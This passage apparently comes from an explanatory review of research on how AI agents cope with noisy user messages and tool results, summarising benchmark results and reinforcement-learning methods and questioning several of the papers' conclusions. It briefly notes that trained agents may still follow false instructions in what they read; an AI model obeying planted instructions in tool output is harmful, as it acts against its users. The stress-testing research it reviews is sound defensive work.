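In this formula, θ is the wording of the instructions for generating noise, x is a user message or tool result, and G(x; θ) is its noisy version. L_deg measures how much the noise lowers the performance of a strong reference agent, A_ref. The condition requires the task to remain solvable. All the tested agents then face noise generated from the same instructions. Because the team chose the noise for the damage it does, the losses are probably larger than ordinary faults would cause.

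Noise lowered success by an average of 20.8%, evidently relative to the original score. The table shows mean success rates (%), calculated from the published results for 25 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

| Test | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 64 | 42 | 56 |
| Delivery, shops and travel (VitaBench) | 41 | 32 | 33 |
| Search | 36 | 29 | not tested |

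Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, because a model can often work out what a muddled user meant but can't reconstruct a missing fact. Their τ²-Bench results fit this conclusion, but on VitaBench the two kinds of noise do almost equal damage. They also report that, among the types of user noise, contradiction does the most harm and ambiguity does limited harm. In their detailed retail results, however, ambiguity lowers every model's score more than contradiction does.

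The paper's claim that reasoning ability doesn't bring robustness is also uncertain. It describes reasoning models that treat noise as a meaningful clue and build elaborate explanations around it. But in its main results, models with reasoning switched on keep a larger share of their original score than the other models on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and a smaller share only on search. With tool noise on τ²-Bench, for example, they keep 69%, compared with 62% for the others. The two groups contain different models, so these results don't show that reasoning helps.

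### Training in noisy environments

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, an overlapping team (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) then tried to train agents to cope with noise using reinforcement learning. Some attempts at each task are noisy and the rest are clean. They calculate each attempt's advantage (Â_i), which measures how well it did relative to others in its group, separately for noisy and clean attempts. This way, a noisy attempt isn't rated poorly merely because its tools failed.

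Training begins without noise. The method then tracks the gap

Δ = P(success | clean) − P(success | noisy)

When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the method makes the noise harsher and adds it to more attempts, up to half of them. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six areas of τ²-Bench and VitaBench. "Clean only" is GSPO, the standard method the team built theirs on.

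| Model | Training | Noisy test | Clean test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.9 | 19.3 | 4.5 |
| | Clean only | 22.1 | 28.6 | 6.5 |
| | Clean and noisy | 25.9 | 29.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 21.5 | 28.7 | 7.2 |
| | Clean only | 27.5 | 35.9 | 8.5 |
| | Clean and noisy | 32.1 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Clean performance does not fall, and is 0.5 to 3 points higher than with clean-only training in all 12 combinations of model and area. These gains are small, and the six comparisons within each model size appear to share one training run, so a lucky run could have raised all six.

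Mixing noisy and clean attempts during training seems to matter. After training with the full method, the smaller model scored 21.5% on delivery tasks with noise and 22.3% without it. When Chen and colleagues made every training attempt noisy, those scores fell to 13.3% and 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's 11.8% and 13.8%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a compatible result from training with random tool errors. Agents tolerated mild noise, but high instability during training reduced their success even in a test without errors.

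It is unclear how new the test was to the trained models. According to the main description, the team generated the training tasks, but according to an appendix, the tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks used for testing. The clean-only models trained on the same tasks, so the comparison between methods may still be fair. Most of the noise used in training was also of types that appear in the noisy test, so the results don't show that the agents would cope with unfamiliar faults.

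The trained agents don't necessarily judge information better. In one retail task, the untrained model found the orders and confirmed the return with the user, then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model solved under noise, the untrained model similarly gathered all the information but didn't take the crucial action. Training also reduced the average number of tool calls under noise from 13.9 to 11.4. The agents seem to have learned to finish the task, which is useful but wouldn't protect them from following false instructions.

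In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on a fault absent from that training by making its first tool call fail with an error such as a timeout. The training recovered about 27% of the performance lost to such errors. On tasks without faults, the model's accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on data without faults, but each figure has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the training may have reduced accuracy modestly.

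That test, too, rewards persistence, since the right response is to call the correct tool again. An agent trained only on solvable tasks may learn never to give up. *Bench2Robust* (2026) notes that PALADIN, an earlier method that trains agents on tool failures followed by recoveries, doesn't control whether a task is still solvable after the failure. *Bench2Robust* therefore holds that agents must also learn to decide when to stop, based on what their tools return.
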